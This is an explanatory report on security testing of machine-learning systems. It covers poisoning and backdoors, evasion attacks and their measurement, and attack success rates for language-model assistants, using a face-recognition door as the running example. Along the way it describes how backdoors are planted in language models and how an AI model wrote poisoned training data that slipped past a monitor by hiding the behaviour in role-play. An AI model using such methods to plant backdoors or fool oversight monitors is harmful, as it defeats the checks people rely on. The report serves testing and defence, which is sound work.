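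There are good reasons not to treat 250 as a universal constant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in this first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Thirteen billion parameters is also small by current standards, and none of the models recognised faces. The study still undermines any acceptance criterion stated as a percentage, because even less than 0.001 per cent of a huge data set could include enough poisoned examples to plant a backdoor.

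### Why random samples miss it

Suppose a training set contains 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and reviewers read 10,000 chosen at random. The chance that they miss any given poisoned document is 0.9999, so the chance that they miss all 250 is 0.9999²⁵⁰, or about 0.975. They therefore have a 2.5 per cent chance of reading even one. To raise that to 95 per cent, they would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At a minute each, that would take 20,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work for one person.

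Sampling works much better on small collections. If the door's training set has 20,000 photographs and 50 of them show the sticker (illustrative figures), a random review of 1,000 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. But the reviewer still has to recognise the problem, and a photograph of a stranger in glasses filed in an employee's folder looks normal to a reviewer who doesn't know the employee.

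### Searching the data

Provenance checks cover every file, so they avoid the sampling problem. The company keeps a record of who took each photograph, when, and which software has processed it since. The supplier computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. On delivery, the company recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. This takes little computation and works for any kind of trigger, but it detects only tampering after the signature, so the signature would still be valid if the dishonest employee had added the strangers' pictures before the list was signed.

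Most text on the public web is unsigned. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text.

Testers can search the examples themselves for outliers and duplicates. To find outliers, they could run all the door photographs through a matcher from a different supplier and look for pictures that lie far from the rest of their folder. The fifty strangers would stand out, but so would some legitimate pictures, such as those of people who had shaved off a beard. To find duplicates, testers could look for content that recurs where it shouldn't, such as one odd phrase in 250 otherwise unrelated documents. Both methods need the complete data and work only if the poison is unusual in some way.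 Reese and colleagues review an attack on image classifiers in which no single poisoned picture looks suspicious or resembles the trigger.

For text, developers also screen the content with another model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic had a Claude model write training examples that would teach a small research model to misbehave without alerting a monitor closely resembling the company's production monitors. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment deliberately favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of several defences. But a determined attacker will also try more than once, so a screen's detection rate on a fixed set of known bad examples probably overstates its value. Denying suppliers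 access to the screen and limiting how often they can resubmit rejected data would help.

Influence estimates measure how training on an example would change the model, whatever the example looks like. The gradient of an example is the list of small parameter changes that training on it would cause. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses gradients to find examples that look benign but make a language model less safe. The method was first tried on models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. Examples with very different content pushed the parameters in similar directions, a similarity that a search by content would miss. But a tester needs a known misbehaviour to trace back to the data, so influence estimates are more useful after an incident than in a search for an unknown trigger.

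In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), an automated auditing agent detected attacks that were hidden in a cipher and had got past both content moderation of the data and safety tests of the model. It had more trouble detecting cases where harmless-looking fine-tuning had accidentally weakened a model's safety slightly.

### Poison that works only in a mixture

A company might train a small model on each delivery of data separately and check how it behaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that this check can fail. Their poisoned data had little effect alone but produced a backdoor once they added clean data of the same kind.

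One experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits. The poisoned pictures showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. After training on these pictures, the network read only 9.8 per cent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding correctly labelled 0s to 4s without the patch raised the figure to 60.5 per cent, while the network almost never misread unpatched digits as 7. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the figure to 6.2 per cent, so the kind of clean data mattered.

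Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned pictures, the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so training can attribute the label 7 to either. Clean pictures of the same digits rule out the digit as the cause, which leaves the patch. A simple regression model with two causes, the task and the trigger, reproduces the general shape of their results, but it doesn't explain why enough poisoned data sometimes works without any clean data.

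In another experiment, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers written by a language model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with them. A second model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German, but when the team mixed in clean lists, it did so for up to 72 per cent of prompts containing the trigger, a first name.

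The language models in these experiments were small and the researchers built the poison themselves, so it is unclear how often this happens by accident or in large training runs. The digit network's poison was also not entirely hidden, since the network nearly always classified patched 0s to 4s as 7, with or without clean data. Even so, the result strongly supports ETSI's separate test level for merged data sets. Each delivery passing on its own is little evidence that a model trained on all of them is free of backdoors, so the company should run its backdoor tests on that model.

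### Searching the finished model

When testers have only the parameter file, they can try to reconstruct the trigger. For each output the attacker might want, they search for one small change that produces this output on many different inputs:

minimise over δ: average over x of L(f(x + δ), t) + λ·size(δ)

Here f is the model, x an ordinary input, t the suspected target and δ the single change applied to every input. L measures how far the output is from the target, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes. The calculation resembles training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the picture changes. For the door system, testers would repeat the calculation with each employee as the target. If most targets require a pattern that covers a third of the face but one requires only a thumbnail-sized patch (illustrative figures), that target deserves a closer look.

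Searching for a trigger needs the model's parameters, some clean photographs and a lot of computing time. It also needs a reasonable guess about the trigger's form, because a search for small patches may miss a colour filter over the whole picture. Triggers in text are harder to find because a tester cannot change a word by a tiny amount, and the number of possible phrases is vast.

Trigger searches also flag models that nobody has attacked. Reese and colleagues call the weaknesses found in such models "natural" trojans and give the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grass. If thick red glasses make strangers match an employee at the door, the company has a problem whether or not somebody planned it.

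Weight analysis is faster because testers don't run the model on any inputs. They compare statistics of its parameters with those of clean models of the same type. The units in a layer can be reordered without affecting the output, so equivalent models may list their parameters in different orders. Testers therefore sort the values before comparing them. The method works best on small models for which testers have a good reference set. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation.

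Testers can train a classifier to recognise backdoored models instead of choosing the suspicious statistics by hand. They produce many clean models and many with known backdoors, extract measurements from each, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can easily learn the peculiarities of those models rather than general signs of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that many detectors still worked when the architecture or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to training settings, model accuracy and trigger characteristics. A company buying a matcher often doesn't know any of these.

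Testers who have few or no reference models can use other methods. One of the most successful trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and then compares them statistically with it. If the suspect model has a backdoor, the students tend to differ from it.

### What TrojAI found

Much of the evidence on these model tests comes from TrojAI, the programme that Reese and colleagues describe. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, started it in 2020, with NIST as a main partner for the evaluations. In each round, the evaluators prepared a set of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams used example models to develop detectors, which they submitted as sealed software packages. The evaluators ran these on models the teams had never seen and published the scores on a leaderboard. The first round, in June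 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds added language tasks, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detectors, and the programme added large language models in April 2024.

The main score was ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. In the April 2024 round, four teams' best detectors scored 1.0.

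The round included only models whose backdoors worked in more than 95 per cent of attempts. The evaluators also tried the four perfect detectors on 12 models they had left out because their backdoors were weaker. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the same kind of experiment lowered the median score by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few to establish how large the drop is in general, but they show that a perfect score can depend on how the organisers chose the backdoors.

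A weak backdoor, which works only some of the time, is still a realistic threat when the model controls a door. If a sticker triggers the backdoor one time in five, an intruder who can make five independent attempts has a 67 per cent chance of getting in (illustrative figures). The attacker may even prefer a weak backdoor because it needs fewer poisoned examples and is harder to notice.

ROC-AUC also doesn't tell the company at what score to reject a matcher. Suppose it picks a threshold at which the detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones, and that 2 per cent of matchers on the market have a backdoor (all illustrative). Of the matchers that the detector flags, only 27 per cent actually have one:

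(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27

An alarm would justify examining more closely or running a second detector, preferably one of a different design. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team.

A company that finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. The programme's last rounds, in 2024, tested ways of repairing models, such as training them further or removing suspicious units. These methods reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues consider removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance an unsolved problem. They also consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for the largest language models. The perfect scores of April 2024 don't contradict this, because the programme did not evaluate models much above seven billion parameters.

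### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

One might hope that better detectors will eventually find every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, they cannot. In their definition, a dishonest trainer produces a classifier together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input and alter it very slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

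"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that can be added to any model using digital signatures. The trainer adds a hidden check for whether fine details of the input form a valid signature, and the model's output changes if they do. Forging a signature without the key is computationally infeasible, so testers who can only send queries cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof does not cover testers who can read the model's internals.

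In the second result, the trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and honest data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. Even testers who have all the parameters and training data cannot efficiently detect the tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. They don't extend to the deep networks in modern face matchers, so it is still unknown whether someone could hide a backdoor this well in such a network.

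In both constructions, the attacker controls the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs trigger the backdoor, and the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If the backdoor works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with full access to the model and an equal number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

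This helps less before an attack than after one, because the defender needs examples known to contain the trigger, and a company that has just bought a matcher has none. If intruders have already used the backdoor, the camera's recordings of them might provide the first examples. Kaneko's proof also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. The signature-based backdoor can survive further training by the customer. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the attacker's small changes, but only if the customer knows roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who expects the noise can plan for it. The customer could also demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure with random numbers the supplier did not choose, but such proofs currently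 require much more computation than the training itself.

Repeating the training of the door's model and comparing the two parameter files might be simpler, but a mismatch would not prove tampering, because the small variations in graphics processors that ETSI describes can make runs differ even without tampering. The company would do better to run the supplier's training code itself, with its own random numbers, and install the resulting file, though it would still have to check the photographs and the code.

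## How is resistance to manipulated inputs measured by attacking the model?

A matcher with clean training photographs and an honest supplier can still open the door to a stranger. Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output, and it requires no access to the training. Testers measure resistance to evasion by attacking the model themselves. They take inputs that the model handles correctly, search for small changes that make it fail, and count the inputs for which they find none.

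Like the search for a backdoor's trigger, this search keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input. It works on one input at a time and tries to increase the loss, the gap between actual and wanted outputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as an optimisation problem:

maximise over δ: L(f(x + δ), y), with δ no larger than ε

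Here x is the original input, y its correct answer, f the model, L the loss and δ the change to the input. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the test allows the attacker to make.

ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* lists the three measures, called norms, that are usually used for the size of a change. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. A value of ε means little unless the norm is given, because a budget of 0.5 is very large in L∞ but modest in L2.

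For the door, testers have to choose whether the attack raises or lowers the similarity score. An intruder wants the similarity between their own picture and some employee's stored list to reach 0.80, so the attack maximises that score. A saboteur who wants to lock an employee out minimises the similarity between that employee's picture and their stored list. Testers should report the two results separately, because the first attack threatens the equipment in the server room and the second keeps a technician from reaching it.

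### A case small enough to solve by hand

In a simple example, a model takes a picture of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. It multiplies each pixel's brightness (0 for black, 1 for white) by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "match" if this score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and one picture scores 2.

If the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the best plan is to darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one, all by the full ε. (This assumes that no pixel is already too close to black or white.) Each pixel then lowers the score by 0.05ε. Together they lower it by 784 × 0.05 × ε = 39.2ε, so the decision flips at

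ε = 2 ÷ 39.2 ≈ 0.051

That is 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture. Each of the 784 pixels changes the score by less than 0.003, but the changes are all in the same direction, so they add up.

Random noise of the same strength would be harmless. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.051 at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically change by 0.05 × 0.051 × √784, or about 0.07. The planned change shifts the score 28 times as much. A tester who only adds random noise could therefore run thousands of tests on this model without finding the problem.

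With an L0 budget, the attacker would switch a few pixels from one extreme to the other. Each switch moves the score by 0.05, so about 40 pixels would be enough.

No search is needed here because each pixel has a fixed effect on the score that is known in advance. In a deep network, a pixel's effect depends on the other pixels. Brightening it may raise the score in one picture and lower it in another, so the best combination of changes is no longer obvious.

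### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs white-box access, because it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list showing how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient at the current picture.
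3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a pixel is now further than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit. This is the "projection". Also keep all pixels between black and white.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model gives a wrong answer or the steps run out.
6. If the model is still right, start again from another random point.

As a formula, one round is

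xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L))

where ∇L is the gradient, sign keeps only its direction for each pixel, and Π is the projection. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε from the original picture. For the model with 784 weights, that one step gives the exact answer. For a deep network, it often misses changes that many small steps would find.

*Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness tests, uses typical settings: a budget of 8/255, steps of 2/255 and 100 repetitions. Four steps can reach the edge of the budget, so the other 96 are used to search for a better combination. ETSI warns that PGD needs careful tuning, especially of the step size. A later version, Auto-PGD, sets the step size automatically. It first explores the whole permitted range, then gradually concentrates on the most promising part.

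To check whether PGD misses stronger attacks, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures from two standard collections. The runs produced many different altered pictures, but the final losses for any one picture were very similar, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do significantly better, but acknowledged that a few much more damaging changes might exist where the search never reached.

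### Attacks that only send queries

Most attackers cannot compute gradients because they don't have the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues classify the attacks these attackers can use by the type of output the model returns.

If the model returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and watching how the score changes. Doing this one pixel at a time for a 784-pixel picture takes 784 queries per step, so practical methods change many pixels at once or search at random. The installer who can read similarity scores in the door's log file has this kind of access.

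If the model returns only a decision, the attacker can start from a picture that the model already gets wrong and gradually change it to resemble the target picture, keeping only changes that the model still gets wrong. A stranger who sees only whether the lock opens would have to work this way. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, which is easy through a software interface but impractical for someone standing in a corridor.

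Attacks often transfer between models, so an attacker can also run PGD on a substitute model and try the resulting pictures on the real matcher. A strict limit on queries is therefore only a partial defence. Testers can use transfer too, and ETSI considers it reasonable to build a database of manipulated inputs and reuse them on other models.

Testers who have full access should still run some query-only attacks. These attacks are weaker in principle, so if one of them beats PGD, something is wrong with the PGD test.

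### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a perturbation budget. Inputs that the model misclassifies without any attack also count as failures.

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard and software library by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives a small example using 50 pictures from CIFAR-10. The model had been through adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. The attack budget was 8/255 in L∞. Before any attack, the model classified 46 of the 50 pictures correctly, or 92 per cent. One version of PGD reduced accuracy to 58 per cent. The tester then ran two versions of Auto-PGD in sequence. The first fooled the model on 19 of the 46 pictures, leaving 27, and the second fooled it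 on one more, leaving 26, for a robust accuracy of 52 per cent.

The model was the same throughout, and only the attacks had improved. When an attack succeeds on a picture, the tester has a concrete input that proves the weakness. When it fails, either no harmful change exists within the budget or the search missed it, and the tester cannot tell which. Robust accuracy measured by attack can therefore only be too high, never too low, apart from the uncertainty that comes from testing a sample. (A mathematical proof, which a later section discusses, approaches the true value from below.)

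Combining attacks picture by picture gives the best estimate. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports such an ensemble figure, which counts a picture as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. This figure can be far below the result for any single attack. If two attacks each leave accuracy at 60 per cent but fool the model on different pictures, the combined figure could be as low as 20 per cent.

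Measuring robust accuracy at one value of ε gives only one point on a curve. Suppose five pictures have scores of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the model with 784 weights. The model's answers flip at budgets of about 0.013, 0.026, 0.051, 0.077 and 0.102. Robust accuracy is 100 per cent without an attack, 60 per cent at ε = 0.03, 40 per cent at 0.06 and zero above 0.102. The full curve can show differences that are not visible at a single budget, since one matcher may do better against tiny changes and another against larger ones. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tests each model at several budgets on 1,024 pictures.

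The curve can also show whether the attack works properly. At ε = 0.5 in L∞, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, so no model can do better than guessing. If the measured curve levels off well above the accuracy of guessing, the attack is broken.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

PGD follows the gradient, so a developer can defeat it by making the gradient useless. If the door's cropping code rounds every brightness value to one of eight levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. The measured robust accuracy is then excellent. But an intruder can still push pixels from one level to the next, and the matcher may be as easy to fool as before.

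Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this was. They examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were supposed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven turned out to rely on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, of which they found three kinds:

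- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as with the rounding.
- Stochastic gradients change at random, because the defence alters the input or the model randomly each time.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, usually because the defence runs many rounds of computation before it answers.

The tester can work around each kind. For shattered gradients, the tester runs the real code to get the output but computes the gradient as if the rounding were a smooth function. For random defences, the tester averages the gradient over many runs. For the last kind, the tester rewrites the problem so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the long computation.

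Athalye and colleagues used these remedies to reduce four of the seven defences to 0 per cent accuracy, one to 5 per cent and one to 9 per cent, within the budgets that the defences' developers had chosen. A few of these defences were meant to be combined with adversarial training, but their figures are for the defence alone. The seventh kept 55 per cent accuracy. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training and kept 47 and 15 per cent.

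Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reasons:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A query-only attack does better than one with full access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds harmful changes where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

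All five signs take little effort to check, and a test report for the matcher should include these checks. *Auto-ART* automates some of this work by comparing white-box with black-box results and applying a threshold of 0.15 to the difference. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case, so passing the checks doesn't guarantee a good test.

Developers learned to look for hidden gradients, but many of their evaluations were still too weak. Vassilev and colleagues recount that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Some of the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Someone who has spent a year building a defence may not be the best person to break it, so the company should probably give this work to people who had no part in building the matcher.

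### Standard attacks and the best current figures

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for such tests in 2019. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* summarises it, testers should use adaptive attacks, apply several different kinds of attack, and verify that each attack has converged, meaning that more steps would not help. AutoAttack, a software package by Croce and Hein, makes much of this routine. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

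- Auto-PGD, aiming for any wrong answer;
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, aiming for particular wrong answers;
- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the nearest point at which the decision changes;
- Square Attack, which changes the picture by random search and needs no gradients.

Square Attack is there largely as insurance. If a defence has hidden its gradients, the other three may fail while this one succeeds.

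RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models under identical conditions. A fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to every defence, so Croce and colleagues restrict which models they accept. A model must generally have usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop during inference. These rules closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. A matcher that breaks one of them needs an adaptive test, whatever its AutoAttack result.

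The table lists the top entries in the main categories. CIFAR-100 contains small pictures like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Data set | Norm and ε | Best robust accuracy | Same model without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
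| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

Ordinary models without a defence have a robust accuracy of 0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at these budgets. So adversarial training works, but on ImageNet even the best model fails on two pictures in five when the attacker may change each pixel by less than 2 per cent of its range. None of these models recognises faces, so the figures are weak evidence of how a particular face matcher would perform.

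The figures can still fall if somebody finds a better attack. For each model, RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy demonstrated so far, and it treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website, reproduces an older copy of the leaderboard with separate columns for the two. One model's robust accuracy was 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but only 64.20 per cent when the attackers also used altered pictures computed on the model its developers had started from. Another model's fell from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent when the testers ran more restarts. AutoAttack had flagged its results for both models as potentially unreliable. For most models in the table, the two columns are identical or differ by less than 0.2 points.

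A small difference can still change which model ranks first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28 per cent for a model called MeanSparse and describes it as the most robust on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues list the same model at 73.10 per cent, behind the current leader at 73.71 per cent.

Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 184 of the 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the data set and budget. Comparing models with different architectures can hide this loss. On ImageNet, the most robust model is more accurate on unaltered pictures than the undefended model on the leaderboard (78.62 against 76.52 per cent) because the undefended model has an older and weaker architecture. At the door,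 lower ordinary accuracy would mean more employees locked out or more strangers accepted by accident every day, whether or not anyone attacked.

A full AutoAttack test can also be slow. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed 5.4 hours on a high-end graphics processor to test one large model on 1,000 pictures. They propose a faster method that compares the outlines in a picture with the places where the model is most sensitive, on the theory that robust models respond to real structure rather than to scattered pixels. It ranked 14 models in about 18 seconds using ten pictures. Across trials with different kinds of model, it put about 84 per cent of pairs of models in the same order as the attacks did. Its scores do not translate directly into accuracy. The method could help a company decide which of a dozen matchers to test thoroughly, but it cannot replace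 the thorough test.

### Do real attackers change pixels?

All the figures in the table are for an attacker who can set every pixel exactly. The person at the door cannot do that, because the camera produces the picture. Many security practitioners suspect that researchers have spent years measuring an attack that hardly anyone uses.

Evidence from the field suggests that attackers often use simple manipulations rather than optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate sites such as banks or shops to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages about which the detector was uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had manipulated to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation. Attacks on face recognition show the same pattern. In the second half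 of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In a later case, according to US prosecutors, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

These cases are biased towards clumsy attacks because they include only those that somebody noticed. A phishing page that completely fooled the detector would not have been among the uncertain ones. Still, an attacker who succeeds with a simple method, such as wearing a wig, has no need for gradient-based attacks.

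*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues instead that the usual test is too harsh. At a perturbation size of 8/255, AutoAttack leaves such obvious traces that even a simple detector catches nearly all the altered images. A system with such a detector would reject them, so the classifier's robust accuracy alone understates the system's security.

An attacker who knows about the detector can look for changes that fool both it and the model it protects. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and they cite later work showing that detecting altered inputs is as hard as building a model that resists them. It therefore makes sense to include the detector in the test, along with an attack designed to get past it. The detector's score against AutoAttack is not a good reason to trust it, because AutoAttack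 was not designed to avoid detection.

A model that withstands the worst pixel changes can still do worse than an undefended model on cruder ones. Croce and colleagues tested models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. An undefended model was right 74.4 per cent of the time, while three models with high robust accuracy managed 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 per cent. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of disturbance, but the fog result shows that testers have to measure each kind they care about.

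Pixel tests remain useful where an attacker can deliver a file directly, for example through the matcher's software interface or by tampering with the cable from the camera. They also show quickly whether a defence has any effect. For other attacks, testers need changes that the attacker in the threat model could make. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, describes a method from Sandia National Laboratories in the US that also prioritises attacks by the access the threat model allows. For the door, this means testing with physical objects, changes of position, and limited numbers of attempts.

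Physical objects have fooled models in several studies. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass as someone else, and stickers that cause a model to misread road signs. Smith and colleagues show a T-shirt whose pattern hides the wearer from a person detector. Such an object has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so its designer optimises an average:

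maximise over δ: average over t of L(f(t(x + δ)), y)

Here t is a randomly chosen change of viewpoint or lighting, and δ is limited to the area of the object, such as the spectacle frames. Testers can do this calculation on a computer, but they should then print the frames and have people wear them in front of the real camera, because printers cannot reproduce every colour and the frames may sit crookedly. The final measurement is the number of successful attempts by people under recorded conditions.

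A pixel budget is a poor way to limit rotations and shifts, because moving a face by one pixel can change thousands of values a great deal even though a person would see no difference. But there are few enough of these changes to try them all. For example, 31 angles and 11 shifts in each direction give 31 × 11 × 11 = 3,751 versions of each picture (illustrative figures). If the matcher gets every version right, the test has ruled out every combination on that list, which a failed attack usually can't do. Testers should include the cropping code, since it may straighten the face before the model sees it, or fail to find a tilted face at all.

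When the system limits queries, testers can also plot the attack's success rate against the number of attempts instead of ε. If a door locks for an hour after five refusals, an attack that needs 1,000 attempts would take more than eight days of uninterrupted effort in front of a camera, and testers can reasonably give it a low priority. The same attack through an unprotected software interface might take minutes. Testers should therefore report how many attacks succeed within 5, 100 and 1,000 queries, and let the company decide which figure applies to which attacker. An intruder who has practised on a substitute model may need only one attempt at the door, so at least one test should assume such practice.

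An intruder can also choose to impersonate whichever employee is easiest, so the company should worry about how many strangers can pass as at least one employee. An attack might work for only 2 per cent of all pairs of a stranger and an employee, yet let 60 per cent of strangers pass as at least one of the 100 employees (illustrative figures).

### Attack success rate for language models

Text has no good equivalent of a pixel budget, the limit on how much an attack may change an image's pixels. A word can't be changed by a small percentage, and a completely reworded request may keep its meaning. For components built on large language models, testers therefore usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that reach a defined goal under stated conditions.

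Attack success rate is also used for image models, and is closely related to robust accuracy. In the example with 50 pictures, the attacks made the model misclassify 20 of the 46 it had originally classified correctly, a success rate of 43 per cent. The other 26 stayed correct, so robust accuracy was 52 per cent of all 50. Athalye and colleagues reported success rates on ImageNet for attacks that had to produce a particular wrong class. They considered this more meaningful than counting any error, because confusing two similar breeds of dog hardly matters.

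Suppose the company adds an assistant to its building software to answer employees' questions about opening hours and room bookings. The assistant can read the door's log but must not reveal who entered the server room. A supplier reports that attacks on the assistant succeed 2 per cent of the time (all figures for the assistant are illustrative). The company can make little use of that figure until it knows how the supplier obtained it.

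The attack's goal has to be specific enough that two testers would count successes in the same way. "Names a person who entered the server room on a given day" meets that standard, but "makes the assistant misbehave" could include a rude answer. The report should also give the rate without any attack. If the assistant reveals a name in 1.5 per cent of ordinary conversations, the attacks have added very little, and the company's problem is that the assistant reveals names even when nobody attacks it.

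The number of attempts matters at least as much. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 2 per cent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − 0.98ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 33 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and an 87 per cent chance in 100. But an average success rate of 2 per cent could also come from testing 50 different goals, of which one always succeeds and 49 always fail. In that case, repeated attempts don't help the attacker, and fixing one weakness would solve the problem. The supplier should report the results for each goal and the number of attempts the testers made, not only an average.

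Effort covers everything the attackers were allowed to use. Trying a list of old prompts from the internet takes almost no effort, and a low success rate may mean only that the developers have seen the list too. A low rate is stronger evidence of resistance when the attackers were a team of specialists with a week, a large computing budget and knowledge of the safeguards. The report should state what the attackers knew, how many queries they sent in preparation, how long they worked, and whether they could change their approach after a refusal.

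Somebody also has to decide which attempts succeeded, and with thousands of answers this is often another language model. Suppose such a judge misses 20 per cent of real successes and wrongly reports 3 per cent of failures as successes. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, the measured rate will be

0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.03 ≈ 0.034

The report would say 3.4 per cent, nearly seven times the true rate, and most of the "successes" would be mistakes by the judge. For the assistant, software could check most answers by comparing them with the names in the log, though it would miss a hint such as "the new colleague from accounting". Where no such check exists, people should review a sample of both the successes and the failures, and the report should give the judge's error rates. (A later section deals with how to compare two success rates statistically.)

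The gap between fixed and adaptive tests appears here too. If attackers can try repeatedly and learn from each refusal, an assistant's safeguard has the same problem as the data monitor that Balcells Obeso and colleagues let a model practise against.

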